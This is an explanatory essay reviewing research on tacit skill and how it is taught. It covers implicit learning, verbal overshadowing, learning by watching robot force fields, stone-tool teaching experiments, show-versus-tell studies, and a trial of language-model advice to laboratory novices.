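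Many psychologists took this to mean that people have a separate, unconscious way of learning. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, objected that such experiments often fail two requirements. The questions must be about the knowledge people actually use, and the test must be sensitive enough to detect what they know. They illustrate the first with experiments from the 1950s in which people said whatever words came to mind and the experimenter murmured approval after every plural noun. People produced more plurals but could not say what earned the approval. Dulany showed in 1961 that they were following a rule, which was to keep naming the same kind of thing. Someone who said "emeralds" and heard approval went on to "rubies", another plural. They knew what they were doing, but the experimenter had asked about a different rule.

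Sugar-factory players may similarly have learned what to do in particular situations, such as keeping 900 workers when output is 9,000 tons. This knowledge is useful and easy to state, but it doesn't help much with the questionnaire, which covers the whole system. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, pointed out that good players stay near the target and so see only a small part of how the factory behaves, while bad players see more of it because their output varies more.

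They tested this on 38 students. In the second of two blocks of 30 turns, students who had seen a wider variety of changes in output hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). Their second experiment supported the idea less well. Students whose target changed from block to block saw more different changes in output than those with a fixed target (an average of 39.5 against 31.1) but answered fewer questions correctly. What students have seen is therefore only part of the explanation, but it is enough to show that a negative correlation needn't come from two opposed kinds of learning.

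Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, reviewed later work on the sugar factory and concluded that players do seem to have conscious access to what they know about it. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, extended the criticism to much of the research on unconscious decisions. They add that researchers should question people before they forget, and give them the same cues they had when they acted. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measurement has weakened the evidence, but think Newell and Shanks understate how much of it remains.

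This dispute is about consciousness, and even if the critics are right, a teacher may still have difficulty explaining a skill. Suppose a researcher shows a player the factory's current output and number of workers, and the player picks the correct output from a list of twelve. The player evidently knows something about the factory, but might still have told a pupil nothing useful. Dienes and Berry (1997) describe the original finding in suitably modest terms, saying that people control a system without being able to describe freely how they make their decisions.

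### Does describing a skill make it worse?

Asking experts to explain a skill might also interfere with it. Live Science's *Golf Tip* describes a study in which Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson had 80 golfers practise a putt until they sank it three times in a row. One group then spent five minutes describing what they had done, while the other did an unrelated verbal task. When they tried the putt again, those who had described it needed twice as many attempts to reach the same standard. Only the more skilled golfers showed this effect, dropping to the level of novices.

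The "more skilled" golfers in this experiment were of intermediate ability. The University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?* reports the researchers' suggestion that professionals who have practised talking about their technique may suffer less from doing so. The experiment also did not look at longer-term effects, so it gives little support to the idea that teaching golf ruins a teacher's game.

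Other work on putting suggests that thinking about a stroke isn't always harmful. In *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics*, Toner and Moran found that expert golfers still holed their putts while deliberately adjusting their technique, although the timing of the stroke changed. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, golfers thought aloud as they played, and both skilled and less skilled players voiced more thoughts on difficult putts than on easy ones. This counts against the idea that good players stop thinking and fits the view that they plan and analyse in more refined ways.

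Flegal and Anderson linked their result to *verbal overshadowing*, in which describing something hard to put into words makes a person worse at remembering it. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler named the effect in 1990. They showed people a film of a bank robbery, and some viewers then spent five minutes describing the robber's face. Of those who described the face, 38% picked him out of eight photographs, compared with 64% of those who had done something else.

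In a large replication that Alogna and colleagues published in 2014, people at 31 laboratories who described the robber straight after the film, then waited 20 minutes to see the photographs, were only about 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who had not described him. In a second round at 22 laboratories, the 20-minute wait came before the description, and the difference was about 16 points. The effect is therefore real, but it depends heavily on timing. Its cause is also unclear. The robber was always among the photographs, so people who had struggled to describe him may simply have become more reluctant to choose anyone.

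The golf experiment counted putts and the robbery experiments counted identifications, so neither finding measures how much people left out of their descriptions. A description could be full and accurate yet still impair the performance of the person who gave it, or it could do no harm and be useless to a listener. The findings do suggest that right before a performance is a bad time to question an expert.

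### What better questions can recover

A more direct way to test an explanation is to see how well someone else can use it. Shanks and St. John describe such a study by Mathews and colleagues (1989), which used an *artificial grammar*, a set of hidden rules for generating strings of letters such as MTTV. After studying enough strings, people can usually tell which new ones follow the rules, though they can't state the rules. In an early experiment, they were right 79% of the time. Mathews and colleagues occasionally interrupted learners and asked them to instruct an imaginary partner. Other people who received these instructions did worse than the learners at judging strings, so the learners had apparently not passed on everything they knew.

 

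The instructions consisted mostly of permitted pairs of letters and other short sequences. This suggested what the learners had picked up, and in 1990 Perruchet and Pacteau followed it up by showing learners pairs of letters and asking how familiar they looked. Learners rated all but three of the 25 pairs from training as more familiar than any new pair. Learners can say almost nothing when asked for the rules of the grammar but a good deal when asked about pairs, so better questioning depends on guessing what form their knowledge takes.

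Surgical researchers now put considerable effort into giving experts the right cues. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021) describes interviews in which nine specialists in heart bypass operations were prompted with video clips of the procedure. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends going through an operation step by step and asking about errors, poor performance and the hardest parts. This would usually involve more than 15 experts and take three to six months. Even the colonoscopy study, with three surgeons, took about 30 hours of analysis. Few apprentices can question their teacher for that long, so in an ordinary lesson an expert will leave out much of what they could explain.

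Some gaps may remain no matter how good the questions are. For example, the colonoscopy checklist includes deciding how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. An interview can show that the trainee has to make this judgement, and perhaps which warning signs to look for. A sensor could even record the force in newtons, but the trainee would still have to learn what that much force feels like in the hand.

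## What can people learn just by watching?

People can learn a lot by watching, even about a force that isn't visible on film. But they usually learn much less than they would from practice, and the kind of learning may be different. They also tend to overestimate how much they have learned.

### Learning about a force by eye

Mattar and Gribble (2005), in *Motor Learning by Observing*, used a robot arm to push people's hands off course. Participants held the end of the arm and moved it quickly to one of eight targets, each 10 centimetres from the starting point. For the first 96 movements the robot did not push. Later, without warning, it pushed the hand sideways with a force that depended on how the hand was moving. If u is the hand's velocity to the right and v its velocity forwards, in metres per second, the force in newtons was

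rightward push = 20v, forward push = −20u.

The force therefore always pushed at right angles to the hand's path, to the right of its direction of travel, and it grew with the hand's speed. Its peak averaged about 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water. Researchers call this a force field. At first it makes the hand swing out in a curve, but with practice people learn to push back by the correct amount at each moment, and their paths become nearly straight.

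Before facing a force field themselves, some participants let go of the robot and watched a video, filmed from above, of another person's arm adapting to one. The video lasted about six minutes, and they watched it twice. Nobody mentioned forces, and the watchers' only task was to say when a movement was too fast or too slow. One group of 12 watched an arm adapt to the same force field they would later face, another group watched an arm adapt to one that pushed the opposite way, and a control group rested for 12 minutes.

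When they first met the force, people who had watched the same field made movements that curved 23% less than those of the controls, and people who had watched the opposite field made movements that curved 18% more. If watching had only made people more alert, or led them to stiffen their arms, either video should have helped. Another group watched someone whose forces changed at random from one movement to the next, and gained nothing, though they had seen the same kinds of curved path. The successful watchers must have learned the direction of the force from the movement of the hand alone.

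Mattar and Gribble tested whether the viewers were consciously working out a strategy, such as pushing to the left. One group did mental arithmetic throughout the video, and their movements still curved 21% less than the controls' did. Another group slowly moved one arm in circles as they watched, and their advantage over the controls was only 10%. Circling the arm without a video had no effect. Mattar and Gribble concluded that this learning relies on the brain systems that control movement and not on conscious strategies. However, the arithmetic was fairly easy, with about 98% of the sums answered correctly, so people may have had some attention to spare.

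At the end, the experimenters asked 36 participants whether the forces they had felt were the ones in the video. Only 14 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. This is weak evidence that the learning was unconscious. As Shanks and St. John argued about the sugar factory, the question may not have been about the knowledge people used. Someone could have noticed that the hand in the video kept swinging out to one side, and used this, without being able to match it to a force felt over 192 movements.

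The force is also easy to describe. The robot pushed to the right of the hand's direction of movement, and it pushed harder the faster the hand moved. Nobody told the participants this, so the experiment doesn't show whether a one-sentence description would have worked as well as the video.

### How watching compares with practice

*A systematic review of observational practice for adaptation of reaching movements* (Rudisch, Holzhauer et al., 2024) covers 18 studies of this kind, with 1,029 young adults. Eleven used force fields. In most of the others, a computer rotated the cursor's path on the screen by 30 degrees, so moving the hand straight ahead sent the cursor off to one side.

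People who had watched someone adapt to the right disturbance did better than controls by an average of 1.71 standard deviations, or 2.16 according to the paper's abstract. Physical practice beat watching by 4.38 standard deviations, but only three studies compared the two, and their results conflict. In one, by Lei and colleagues, people who had rested missed the target's direction by an average of 26.7 degrees, compared with 19.7 for those who had watched and 6.5 for those who had practised. Watching therefore gave about a third of the benefit of practice, and figures from Larssen and colleagues suggest a similar fraction. In the third study, by Ong and colleagues, people who watched did about as well as people who practised.

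In a more recent study of a different task, people also learned by watching, but less than by practising. In *Daytime sleep following observational practice* (Panzer, Hofstetter and colleagues, 2026), some students spent 99 trials learning to bend and straighten one elbow in a pattern lasting 1.3 seconds, while others sat nearby and watched. Ninety minutes later, the watchers followed the pattern less accurately than the students who had practised, but more accurately than those students had on their first trials.

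Suppose someone has practised with a cursor that moves 30 degrees to the right of the hand, and now aims well to the left without thinking about it. When the cursor goes back to normal, this person keeps missing to the left for a while. This error, called an *aftereffect*, shows that practice has changed how the brain turns an intended movement into commands to the muscles, and that the person cannot simply switch the change off. Someone who had just decided to aim left could stop as soon as it was no longer necessary, and would show little or no aftereffect.

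The four rotation studies that compared practising with watching found average aftereffects of 8 to 20 degrees in people who had practised and 1 to 3 degrees in people who had watched. The review's abstract describes the watchers' aftereffects as absent, but small ones may exist, since no study compared watchers with people who had neither practised nor watched.

The most likely explanation for the small aftereffects is that watchers work out where to aim, whereas practice recalibrates the movement itself. Ong and colleagues found that watchers coped with the rotated cursor as well as people who had practised, yet had an aftereffect of about 2 degrees, compared with 11 after practice. If watching were only a weaker form of practice, the watchers should have improved less too. According to *Watch and Learn* (2012), watchers in such experiments can also describe the rotation more accurately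 than people who have practised with it. A deliberate strategy may even interfere with recalibration. In *Combining Observation and Physical Practice* (2021), people who mixed watching with practice had smaller aftereffects than people who did the same amount of practice and rested in between.

If that is right, people in the rotation experiments could put most of what they learned by watching into words. Force fields may be different, because a person can deal with a rotated cursor by aiming somewhere else, but a rule for countering a push that changes with speed is harder to follow. Some evidence also suggests that the motor system takes part in learning from force-field videos. Rudisch and colleagues describe experiments in which stimulating a nerve in the arm during the video disrupted learning, and inhibiting the motor cortex with magnetic pulses reduced it.

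Only one force-field study in the review, by Wanda and colleagues, looked for aftereffects, and it found almost none in people who had only watched. Williams and Gribble found that people tested with their right arm gained as much from watching a left arm as a right one, so they had probably not learned commands for particular muscles. Work from more laboratories would help, because two research groups produced 14 of the 18 studies, one using mainly force fields and the other mainly rotations. The reviewers rated none of the studies at low risk of bias.

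### The value of watching mistakes

An expert who has fully adapted to a robot's force field moves the hand in a nearly straight line. On film, this looks much like moving without the force field, because the arm's push cancels the robot's and neither is visible. Someone who sees only perfect performances may not realise there is anything to learn.

In *Effect of Trial Order and Error Magnitude on Motor Learning by Observing* (Brown, Wilson and colleagues, 2010), some people watched only movements with large errors, others only accurate ones, and others a mixture. Watching large errors affected their later performance most, though a mixture also worked. The order of the movements made no difference, so people did not need to see the errors shrink. Bernardi and colleagues did find that scrambling the order reduced learning, but their videos showed reaches in only one direction. Rudisch and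 colleagues point out that performers adapt more slowly when reaching in eight directions, so the watchers in the 2010 study would have seen more large errors.

People can learn from watching only accurate performances if they can see the correction being made. In several of the rotation experiments, watchers saw only accurate trials, but they could see the hand go one way and the cursor another. Experiments on lifting have given mixed results. *Observation of Both Skilled and Erroneous Object Lifting* (2019) reports that watching skilled lifts helped people use the right force on two objects that looked identical but differed in weight. An earlier study, which used an object that was surprisingly light for its size, had found that only watching errors helped. The 2019 paper suggests that watchers in that study may have been misled by the object's size and paid too little attention to the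 lift.

Teachers who demonstrate only what they do well may leave out the most useful part. When a surgeon's hand moves steadily, a trainee cannot see how much resistance it is overcoming.

### Reading weight and intention from movement

Movement can reveal things that the performer never mentions. Runeson and Frykholm (1981), in *Visual perception of lifted weight*, filmed a person lifting and carrying a box so that only 21 bright patches were visible. Observers could judge the box's weight from how the patches moved. In a study two years later, the lifters tried to mislead observers about the weight, but their movements still contained enough information for an accurate judgement, according to *Perception of box lifting in a point light display paradigm*.

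Observers may be this accurate only in particular circumstances, according to *The limits of visual mass perception* (2009), which varied the display, the speed of the lift and the strength of the lifter. Strength complicates the judgment because a box that makes one person strain may look light in the hands of another. Hamilton, Joyce and colleagues (2005) also mention evidence that people perceive deceptive lifts differently from honest ones. Even so, people seem to use these cues when they cooperate in everyday tasks. *Unveiling the invisible* (2024) reports that when one person hands an object to another, the receiver uses signs of its weight to plan how firmly to grip it.

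A lifter who knows the weight of a box could say it, but usually doesn't. The advantage of a demonstration is that it shows the weight even if the lifter doesn't think to mention it.

Intentions are harder to see. In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) recorded people reaching for a bottle to either drink or pour from it. A statistical classifier using 16 measurements of the movement, such as wrist height, correctly identified the intention in 92.3% of grasps. Human observers did far worse, scoring 0.608 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, when they watched videos of the 100 most typical grasps that stopped as the fingers touched the bottle. On a fuller set of 256 grasps, they did no better than chance. When the researchers picked out grasps that strongly showed the features observers rely on, people were right 68% of the time.

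In a more ordinary scene, even this modest ability may disappear. Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, filmed actors at a table grasping a cup either to drink from it or to move it, with hats hiding their eyes. In this preregistered experiment, 49 viewers identified the actor's intention correctly 46.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Nobody measured the actors' movements, so the grasps may have differed too little for anyone to tell them apart. But Naish and colleagues (2013) did measure differences between reaching for something to eat it and reaching to put it elsewhere, and observers still failed to detect them.

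A performance can therefore contain information that people watching cannot use. In principle, a machine that precisely measured the performer's wrist movements could learn something that a human apprentice would miss.

### Why watching feels more useful than it is

*Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports a survey in which 72% of 500 people chose watching others as the most effective aid to learning a skill, ahead of written or spoken instructions. The researchers then showed other people a short video of a skilled performance either once or 20 times in a row. One video showed a dart hitting the bullseye, another a moonwalk, and a third a computer game in which the player traces a path with reversed controls. After watching, people predicted how well they would do on a single attempt. They then made the attempt themselves, except in the darts experiment, where a separate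 group did.

| Task | Predicted after 1 viewing | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 1 viewing | Actual after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darts (0–100 points) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalk (rated 1–10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing game (0–100%) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Predictions rose in all three tasks, while none of the changes in actual performance was statistically significant.

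These experiments do not show that watching is useless. Everyone saw the video at least once, so the experiments don't measure what the first viewing taught. Nobody went on to practise, which watching might have made more effective. If Brown and colleagues are right about errors, the videos were also poor teaching material, because each showed the same success 20 times. By contrast, the watchers in the robot experiment saw 96 different movements, many of them inaccurate, and only had to adjust a familiar kind of reach. Kardas and O’Brien suggest that the motor system may respond less to complex, unfamiliar actions, or that viewers may not look in the right place, such as at a moonwalker's hips.

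Watching can also improve people's perception of a skill without improving their performance. In *Observational practice benefits are limited to perceptual improvements* (2010), people who watched a new pattern of coordinating both hands became as good at distinguishing it from other patterns as people who had practised it, but watching did not help them produce it.

People seem to grow overconfident from watching because they can follow the steps but overlook how it feels to carry them out. Kardas and O'Brien showed people a video of a man pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. Those who saw it 20 times felt they had learned more than those who saw it once, but when the researchers cropped out his movements, the extra viewings made no reliable difference.

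In the last experiment, museum visitors watched a video of someone juggling three bowling pins. They watched it 20 times in a row and then rated how much they had learned. Some then held the pins for a minute without juggling, and their average rating fell from 3.1 to 2.2 out of 7. Others read that each pin weighed 1.6 kilograms and was 38 centimetres long, and their ratings hardly changed.

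## Which teaches better, showing or telling?

Whether showing or telling teaches better depends on what the learner has to pick up. In one experiment, spoken instructions alone taught novices almost nothing about breaking sharp flakes off a stone. In another, typed messages conveyed a rule about coloured shapes better than demonstrations did. Unlike the force-field experiments, each of these taught the same thing with and without words.

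### Making stone tools

About 2.5 million years ago, early relatives of modern humans began making simple stone tools that archaeologists call Oldowan. The knapper strikes a lump of flint near its edge with a hammerstone, and a sharp flake splits off if the blow lands in the right place and the edge has a suitable angle. Researchers have taught this skill to modern students to find out whether toolmaking favored the evolution of language. The experiments are also a good way to compare teaching methods, because few people already know how to knap flint, and researchers can count, weigh and measure the flakes.

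In *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018) divided 71 people from two universities into four groups. One group had no instruction. The other three each had five minutes with the same skilled tutor, who taught one group with speech, one with gesture and one with both. Everyone then had 20 minutes to make as many usable stone flakes as possible. The table gives the average for each group. The quality score is higher for flakes with a long cutting edge for their weight.

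| Instruction | People | Usable flakes | Share of flakes usable | Cutting edge | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4.3 | 15% | 18.8 mm | 1.7 |
| Speech only | 23 | 3.3 | 19% | 18.6 mm | 2.1 |
| Gesture only | 27 | 5.8 | 27% | 24.7 mm | 3.0 |
| Gesture and speech | 11 | 5.6 | 30% | 28.7 mm | 3.8 |

On all four measures, the people who had only speech did worse than those who had only gesture, and not significantly better than those who had no instruction. They still rated their instruction higher than the uninstructed group did on two of three questions, so listening to an explanation, like watching a video, can feel more useful than it is.

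This is strong evidence against one tutor's five-minute talk, but a longer or better explanation might have helped. Cataldo and colleagues also group visual demonstration with gesture when discussing earlier work, so it is unclear how much the pupils gained from watching someone strike flint and how much from pointing or mime.

*Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) compared five ways of learning to make stone tools in a study of 184 people. Some pupils had flint, a hammerstone and a few flakes that their tutor had made, and had to work out the rest. Others could also watch the tutor at work, but not interact. In the third condition, called basic teaching, tutors could slow down, turn to give a clear view and adjust the pupil's grip. A fourth group could also use gestures, and a fifth could use both gestures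 and speech.

Pupils learned for five minutes, made flakes from a fresh piece of flint, and then taught the next person in a chain. These are the researchers' estimates for the first pupil in each chain, who learned from a trained knapper.

| What the pupil had | Usable flakes | Share of flakes usable | Chance of a usable flake per blow | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished flakes | 15.8 | 55% | 3% | 13.0 |
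| The above, plus watching | 18.3 | 58% | 4% | 15.7 |
| The above, plus basic teaching | 19.6 | 72% | 6% | 15.4 |
| The above, plus gestures | 21.7 | 72% | 7% | 19.8 |
| The above, plus speech | 25.2 | 73% | 10% | 23.6 |

Watching alone added little, perhaps because, as Morgan and colleagues suggest, the blow is too quick for a viewer to see exactly where the stone lands or at what angle. The share of usable flakes rose most, from 58% to 72%, when tutors could slow down and help the pupil without words.

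The people whom pupils only watched also had a different aim from the teachers. The researchers paid them for their own flakes so that they would concentrate on knapping, but paid the teachers partly for their pupils' results. Ho, Littman and colleagues found in *Showing versus Doing* (2016) that people behave differently when they mean to show a task than when they are just doing it.

The two research teams disagree about whether speech adds anything to gesture. Morgan and colleagues report strong evidence across their six measures that it does. Cataldo and colleagues object that the difference was not significant on any single measure, and they found no significant difference in their own experiment. Both descriptions of the 2015 results may be accurate, because the estimates favour speech on every measure but are imprecise. For total quality, the plausible range is 14.6 to 26.7 with gesture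 alone, and 17.0 to 31.9 when pupils and tutors could also talk.

Cataldo and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence against speech because only 11 people had both speech and gesture. On average, those 11 did better than the gesture group on three of the four measures. Morgan and colleagues had no group that learned from speech alone, so they could not test whether words would work without anything to look at.

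Any benefit from speech soon faded as pupils became teachers, and by the fifth person in a chain, all five groups performed about equally badly. Transcripts of the talking groups showed that later teachers said less, and that less of it was correct. Advice about which edge to strike survived fairly well, but correct information about the angle of the edge and the ridges that carry the force soon disappeared. Morgan and colleagues think that time to practise between lessons would have preserved more.

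### Remembering what to do next

Speech may help more with choosing where to strike than with striking. Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, taught 30 novices the alternating method, in which the knapper removes a flake, turns the stone over and strikes the scar the flake left. They all used identical bricks, which break much like flint. Ten novices only watched an expert, ten could also exchange gestures with him, and ten could watch him, listen to him and ask questions. Half an hour later, they all worked alone on a second brick.

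While the expert was there, the gesture group used the method for 59% of their flakes and the speech group for 80%. When they worked alone, the figures fell to 5% and 53%. People who had only watched used it for 6% of their flakes at first and 2% later, although the expert had used it in front of them throughout.

The gesture group apparently followed the expert's prompts without understanding the rule behind them. The rule takes one sentence to state, and people who had heard it could repeat it to themselves afterwards. Speech made less difference to the striking. The speech group removed somewhat more material per blow than the gesture group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the expert removed far more than either. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in skill. It also doesn't separate the benefit of hearing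 an explanation from the benefit of being able to ask questions.

Two earlier studies of more advanced stone tools found no clear benefit from speech. Putt and colleagues (2014) taught 13 people to make handaxes with speech and demonstration, and 11 without speech. The handaxes were equally good on three measures, but the speech group's flakes were worse. Morgan and colleagues note that the speech group copied the instructor's technique more accurately but lacked the skill to make it work. Ohnuma and colleagues (1997) taught the Levallois technique to two groups of ten, one with speech and one without, and found no difference. But the experimenter judged each attempt only as a success or a failure, which could hide a modest advantage.

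### Conveying a rule

Language teaches better than demonstration when the learner needs to learn a rule and the actions are easy. In *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people played a computer game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a figure around the screen and collect shapes, some of which gained a point while others lost one. Each shape was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. The teacher could see which shapes gained points. After each round, some teachers typed messages to the learner, while others played the round again as the learner watched.

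The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as all pink shapes being good. A harder rule was

good = (solid and pink) or (hollow and blue).

The researchers measured a rule's complexity by the length of its shortest logical statement. The rule above has a complexity of 4 because it includes four features. The simplest rules had a complexity of 1 and the hardest 6. After ten rounds, the learners said what each of the eight kinds was worth.

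Among the 208 pairs who finished, messages worked better than demonstrations, and the gap widened as the rules became more complex. If c is a rule's complexity, the researchers' statistical model gives the advantage of messages, in log-odds of a correct answer, as

2 × [0.38 + 0.11(c − 3.67)].

The odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with messages as with demonstrations for the simplest rules, 2.3 times as high for the middle ones and 3.6 times as high for the hardest. Learners who saw demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. For instance, someone who watches a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good and nothing else is.

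Sumers and colleagues thought that messages worked because teachers could name the features that mattered. They tested this in a second experiment, which 284 pairs completed, using only the simple and middle rules. Half the teachers could see where the good and bad shapes were but not their colour, form or filling, so they couldn't type "solid pink" and had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative". With the middle rule, their learners did far worse than learners whose teachers could see the features. With the simple rules, their learners mostly worked out the answer in the end but scored fewer points along the way than those who saw demonstrations.

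Hiding the features made almost no difference to teachers who demonstrated. Three-quarters of their demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the round, so these teachers were mostly just playing well, which they could do without knowing what the learner saw. The learner had to do most of the work. With the middle rule, teachers who demonstrated found the game easy, while their learners found it hard.

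Even the teachers who could not see the features could have conveyed the rule in words. One typed the value of every object in every round, which gave an attentive learner enough information to work out the rule. Hardly anyone else took that much trouble. The experiment is therefore evidence about what people can conveniently say in a chat window, not about the limits of language.

### When teacher and learner see different things

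An earlier version of the game gave a more dramatic result. In Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, 164 pairs played with objects worth anything from −10 to 10 points, depending on colour and shape. Some teachers saw both the values and the learner's colours and shapes, and others saw only the values. These were the learners' average final scores:

| Teacher could see | Messages | Demonstrations |
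|---|---|---|
| Values, colours and shapes | 100 | 98 |
| Values only | 59 | 105 |

People who played alone with no teacher also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who couldn't see the colours and shapes didn't help on average. Players who could see the values for themselves averaged 168, so even the best teaching left plenty to learn.

When teachers could see everything, learners scored almost equally well with messages and demonstrations, but they learned different things. For half the players, the most valuable objects were pink circles. Only learners who received typed messages from a fully informed teacher valued that combination as highly as they should have. Those who saw demonstrations learned more reliably that circles in general were worth collecting, but were less clear about how much the colour mattered. Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with a demonstration to convey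 the general idea, then correcting the details in words.

The teachers could probably have given better demonstrations. Their own scores did not count, so they could have picked up a bad object on purpose as a warning, or collected a single object to show its value. The researchers found no clear sign that the teachers used such strategies. A teacher who chose examples to rule out the learner's likely mistakes might have conveyed the colours too.

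Language might have an advantage in these games only because people already have words like "pink" and "circle". To test this, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) trained pairs of neural networks that began with no shared words (*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*). One network in each pair learned to teach the other which coloured shapes were valuable, using either strings of arbitrary symbols or chosen examples. On cases that were not in the training data, examples worked better when there were three colours and three shapes, but symbols worked better when there were four or more of each.

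This suggests that language can be better for complicated rules even if nobody has supplied the vocabulary in advance. But the networks had developed a shared code over 128,000 practice games before the test. The teacher could also give only two examples, however many colours and shapes there were, although more examples would probably not have closed the gap. When the researchers allowed more than two in the version with four colours and four shapes, the learner improved little.

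### Describing a movement to a computer

The path of a swinging door is harder to put into words than a pink circle. El Alaoui and colleagues had 12 people describe movements to their 3D design software. Each movement appeared as a translucent animation with no verbal description, so participants limited to speech had to find the words themselves.

Participants were satisfied with the result in 47% of trials with speech alone, 69% with speech and pointing, and 89% when they could also show sizes with two hands and use hand movements. The increase from 69% to 89% was not statistically significant.

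The largest gain was for a door. Only 3 of the 12 people finished it to their own satisfaction using speech alone, but all 12 did when they could use every kind of input. The gains were smaller for a waving flag (from 7 people to 11) and a flock of birds (from 7 to 9). A door's movement depends on where the hinge is and which way the door swings, and one sweep of the hand can show both.

Participants' satisfaction does not show that the results were more accurate, however. The shape of the flag's wave matched the original in 9 of 12 trials with every kind of input and in 5 of 12 with speech alone, but neither this difference nor any on the other 13 measures of accuracy was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nine participants said they would keep the full version, but they also found it more physically demanding than speaking.

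### Adding words to a demonstration

In most lessons, a teacher shows and talks at the same time. Sha and Chiu (2025), in *Effect of guided dual-sensory information on motor learning outcomes*, studied what narration adds to a video of a basketball shot. They taught 132 pupils, aged about 13, over three weeks. One class watched a silent video, another watched it with a spoken explanation, and a third watched it with both the explanation and red frames that flashed around the part of the body to look at. All three classes practised between viewings.

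The narration improved pupils' knowledge of the shot. On an 18-question test, those who watched without narration averaged 9.75, compared with 12.41 for those who had narration and 13.00 for those who had narration and markers. This is unsurprising because the questions covered points the narrator had explained, such as where to hold the ball before shooting.

The effect on the pupils' shooting was less clear. Three experts scored each pupil's technique without knowing which video the pupil had seen. After training, the average score was 6.7 for pupils who had seen the silent video, 7.5 for those who had narration, and 8.5 for those who had narration and markers. Only the difference between the silent video and the version with both additions was statistically significant, and it was still there two days later.

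Pupils took ten shots to test accuracy, for a maximum of 20 points, and averaged 8.3, 9.5 and 10.4 in the same order. Sha and Chiu report that the class with markers scored higher than the silent-video class immediately after training, but the overall difference among the three classes was just short of statistical significance. Each class saw only one version of the video, so other differences between the classes may have affected the results.

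Showing can also help people remember what they are told. In *Action-Based Encoding Improves Instruction Following in Children and Adolescents*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) read out short lists of actions, such as tapping a white basket and pushing a blue ruler. After each action, the listener had a few seconds either to repeat it quietly or to watch a video of someone doing it. Both the 39 children aged 8 and 9 and the 40 adolescents aged 12 to 14 remembered more of the lists when they watched than when they repeated the words. Doing the action themselves helped about as much as watching.

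Everyone in that experiment heard the instructions, so it compares words alone with words and a demonstration. Any child could already do the actions, but the children had to learn which object came next and what to do with it. Conversely, Lombao and colleagues found that spoken explanation helped people retain a method they had seen, so words and demonstrations may each help people remember the other.

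### AI advice at the laboratory bench

Language models now give detailed practical advice to people who have nobody to show them what to do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether such advice helps beginners in a real laboratory. Models had already beaten experts on written tests of biological knowledge, but it was unclear whether they could help people do laboratory work. In a preregistered trial, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without help from models available in mid-2025. The help made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks.

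The experiment did not compare the models' advice with a demonstration, so we cannot conclude that the novices needed someone to show them what to do with their hands. Novices may also fail because they ask the wrong question, cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, or lose track of a long procedure. Hong and colleagues raise the possibility that beginners may be unable to draw out a model's expert knowledge. A demonstrator standing next to them might help with any of these problems, as well as showing them how to move.

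To find out whether hands-on skill was the obstacle, researchers would need to record where each person went wrong, or add a group that watched an expert do the same work. The models may also have had an effect even though the difference was not significant, and later models are considerably more capable.

### Matching the method to the content

Showing seems to teach better when the learner has to see where a movement goes, as when striking a piece of flint. The same is probably true of the swing of a door, though the evidence is weaker. Telling teaches a rule better, provided the learner already understands its words and the teacher can see what they refer to. If the teacher can't see or name the relevant features, a demonstration is safer, because people can often act correctly without knowing how the learner would describe the situation.

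Many skills combine things that are easier to state, such as how long a bowline's tail should be, with things that are easier to show, such as how the hands move to tie it. A teacher who uses only one method will teach some parts of the knot badly.

These conclusions come mostly from very short lessons. The flint-knapping pupils had five to fifteen minutes with a tutor, whereas people in communities that still make stone tools apprentice for several years. Morgan and colleagues suspect that more teaching would at first widen the gaps between methods, and that the gaps would close only after long practice.

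## How much information does a demonstration carry, and what does it leave open?

A demonstration can convey more information about exactly where a movement goes than a sentence can, but much less about a general rule. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, can be used to estimate both amounts roughly. A demonstration also leaves open which of its features matter, so learners have to work that out using knowledge from elsewhere.

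### Counting in bits

Information, in Shannon's sense, is a reduction in uncertainty. If a learner starts with N equally likely possibilities and a lesson leaves n of them, the lesson has conveyed

log₂(N/n) bits.

One bit therefore cuts the possibilities in half, and two bits cut them to a quarter.

Suppose a teacher wants to convey how far to open a door that swings through 180 degrees. The learner starts with no idea of the angle, then sees where the door stops and can judge the angle to within a band 4 degrees wide. There are 45 such bands, so seeing the door conveys log₂45, or about 5.5 bits. If the teacher instead picks one of eight phrases, such as "just ajar" or "halfway", the learner gets at most log₂8 = 3 bits. The phrases convey less if the learner can partly predict them. A teacher who says "halfway" half the time and uses the other seven phrases equally often conveys 2.4 bits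 on average.

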